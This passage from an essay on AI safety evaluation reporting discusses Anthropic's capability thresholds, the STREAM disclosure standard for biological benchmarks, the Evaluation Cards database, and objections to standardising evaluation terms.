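Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a clearer case. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic judged that using the model inside the company did not double its rate of progress. The day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in an update to its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects a certain acceleration, and the filing was based on what Anthropic expected from future models. Both statements could therefore be accurate, but someone who read only the system card would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not met its threshold.

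A company may add protections even when a model stays below a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that Anthropic introduced protections for Mythos 5 in response to CB-2, although it had judged that the model fell short of that threshold. The post proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds. These would describe Anthropic's practice more accurately and let outsiders see when a model is approaching the limit. But each new level would need to be tied to stated test results, or companies would just have more terms to interpret.

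Researchers can't pool evidence when every company measures something different. If five companies each ran a trial with ten people per group, using the same task, comparison and scoring, pooling the results would lower the smallest effect they could reliably detect from about 1.26 standard deviations to about 0.57. The pooled result would be an average across the five models, not the effect of any one of them, but it would still be useful because each trial alone can reliably detect only large effects. Researchers can't average a rating from 0 to 4 with a count of critical errors or a guess at the working days saved.

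### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

STREAM, published in 2025, is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its developers, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research centre GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They drew partly on medicine, where researchers follow shared guidelines, called CONSORT, on what to include when they report a clinical trial.

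The table lists the standard's six groups of criteria and shows what a reader of the Mythos 5.1 biology chapter would find about one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test.

| What STREAM asks for | The Virology Capabilities Test in the Mythos 5.1 card |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance: the ability and threat model concerned, the results that would establish or rule out the ability, and a sample question with a response | Gives the threat model and a score it would consider notable, but no sample question |
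| Construction and grading: the number and type of questions, the scoring method, how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria, who or what did the grading, and how far graders agreed | Gives the question type and scoring method, but not the number of questions |
| Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used to draw out ability | Mentions the new reasoning settings, but leaves some doubt about the version behind each score |
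| Model performance: typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Gives the average with a confidence interval, and compares the old and new versions of the test for two earlier models |
| Baseline: who the human participants were, how they were recruited and motivated, and how they scored; or why there were none, with another comparison | Gives the experts' average, but not who they were |
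| Interpretation: the conclusion and its evidence, what would prove it wrong, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results, and notable disagreements | Ties the result to a cautious conclusion about known weapons |

Some of the missing details may be in Anthropic's earlier cards, where it refers readers for full descriptions. That is a reasonable way to keep a 200-page document from growing, but it only works if the test has not changed since, and Anthropic had just updated this one.

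STREAM is intended as both a checklist and a scoring rubric, and it illustrates the scoring by grading a stylised report. A high score would show only that a company had described its test well, not that the test or its conclusions were sound. For example, a company could disclose everything about a quiz that was far too easy, but readers would then have enough information to notice the problem.

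The last group of criteria may be the most useful for decisions. It includes what result would have proved the company wrong, which thezvi asked Anthropic, and how much time was allowed for interpretation, which matters because companies test in a hurry. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release on 17 November. That left OpenAI little time to act on the final report, although it had received the preliminary findings more than two weeks before the release.

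Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a sample question about a dangerous pathogen could help someone trying to cause harm. STREAM lets developers leave such details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is better than just saying the details are secret, because someone without a product to sell has seen the evidence. It depends on having enough qualified, independent reviewers.

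STREAM's full criteria apply only to benchmarks. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, and red-teaming is outside the first version's scope. In biology, this leaves out much of the evidence that companies now rely on most. Many of the criteria would transfer easily. Instead of writing "red-teaming found no meaningful uplift", a company could supply all six missing facts in two more lines, as in this invented example: "Twelve virologists questioned a helpful-only snapshot with web search for 16 hours each and gave it a median rating of 1 out of 4. None worked without the model, and we would have treated a median of 2 as meaningful."

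### Collecting published results in one format

STREAM depends on companies writing better reports. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead gather what companies and others have already published and put it into a common format. They reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, extracted 730 recommendations from them and interviewed people who produce or use evaluations. The resulting website covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

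Software collects the results from public sources and matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4". It then gives each score a path with up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the metric. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The path shows that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported this score for accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500. Someone comparing it with another model's score on all of MATH would see that the two scores cover different sets of questions.

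For each result, the site also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether results from different sources are comparable. Researchers and policymakers see different versions of the page.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so almost none of the results had been independently checked in public. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

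Some of these figures may make reporting practice look worse than it is. A result counts towards the 96.5% whether it lacks one setting or all of them, and a setting that a company mentions in a footnote may never reach the database. When developers and outsiders had both reported a result, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. Outsiders may do better partly because the database can import records directly from common testing software, which logs settings automatically. The disagreement between organisations is harder to dismiss. Organisations may be more inclined to repeat tests they doubt, which would inflate the figure, but it still shows that tests with the same benchmark name often differ in procedure or result.

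Governments are also working on common practice. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide to automated evaluation, the area where agreement is easiest. If government institutes and companies all adopted the guide's definition of an uplift study, they would still have to state which status quo they meant, though the shared definition would make it easier to ask them for this detail.

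### Whether it is too early for common terms

The main objection to standard terms is that evaluation methods are still immature, and a standard could stop them from improving. Anthropic's plan to drop its DNA screening test supports this. If a regulator had made that test compulsory in 2025, companies would still be spending effort on a score they no longer trusted. On the RNA task, Anthropic found that two new measures, the median design and the predictions for the best 5% of sequences, distinguished recent models better than the old measures did. A fixed standard might have kept the old measures and hidden the differences between models.

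Standards may also favour results that are easy to count. The format that Reuel and colleagues built has an obvious place for a benchmark score but none for a virologist's observation that a model never disagrees with its user. Observations like that outweighed the scores in Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. If a regulator ranked companies by how complete their records were, a company that ran many simple quizzes could rank above one that spent months on difficult work with experts.

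Reuel and colleagues call their reporting format permissive and don't require evaluators to fill in every field. They also left out most decisions that don't appear in published material, such as pilot runs, because requiring them would recreate the burden that has kept people from adopting earlier reporting schemes. This makes the format easier to use, but it also biases the record towards information that software can extract. Tests often go wrong in the stages it leaves out, such as pilot runs and early changes of plan.

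Disclosing a method doesn't require anyone to keep using it, which answers the first objection. Anthropic changed its measures for the RNA task, explained why, and continued to judge the model by the old ones so that readers could compare it with its predecessors. Similarly, companies that follow STREAM disclose how they elicited a model's abilities but can choose their own technique. STREAM's developers call it version 1 because they expect to revise it. Requiring companies to state who the testers were and which safeguards were on would have made as much sense for the chatbots of 2023 as it does for GPT-6.2 Astra.

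This reply works well against the fear that methods will be frozen, but less well against the concern about a bias towards what can be counted, because any form that people can score will tempt companies to improve the score. A partial remedy is to give most weight to questions that are hard to answer well with simple quiz results, such as how the test relates to the threat and what result would have changed the decision. A company that had run only quizzes could fill in every technical field, but it would still have to explain why the quiz results justified releasing the model.

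Disclosure also adds work for staff who are already testing under time pressure. For a benchmark the extra work should be small, since the testing software can record most of the settings. An exercise with experts takes more, because somebody has to document the participants, their hours and their disagreements. But these exercises are also the hardest for outsiders to repeat, which leaves them little besides the written record to judge the results by.
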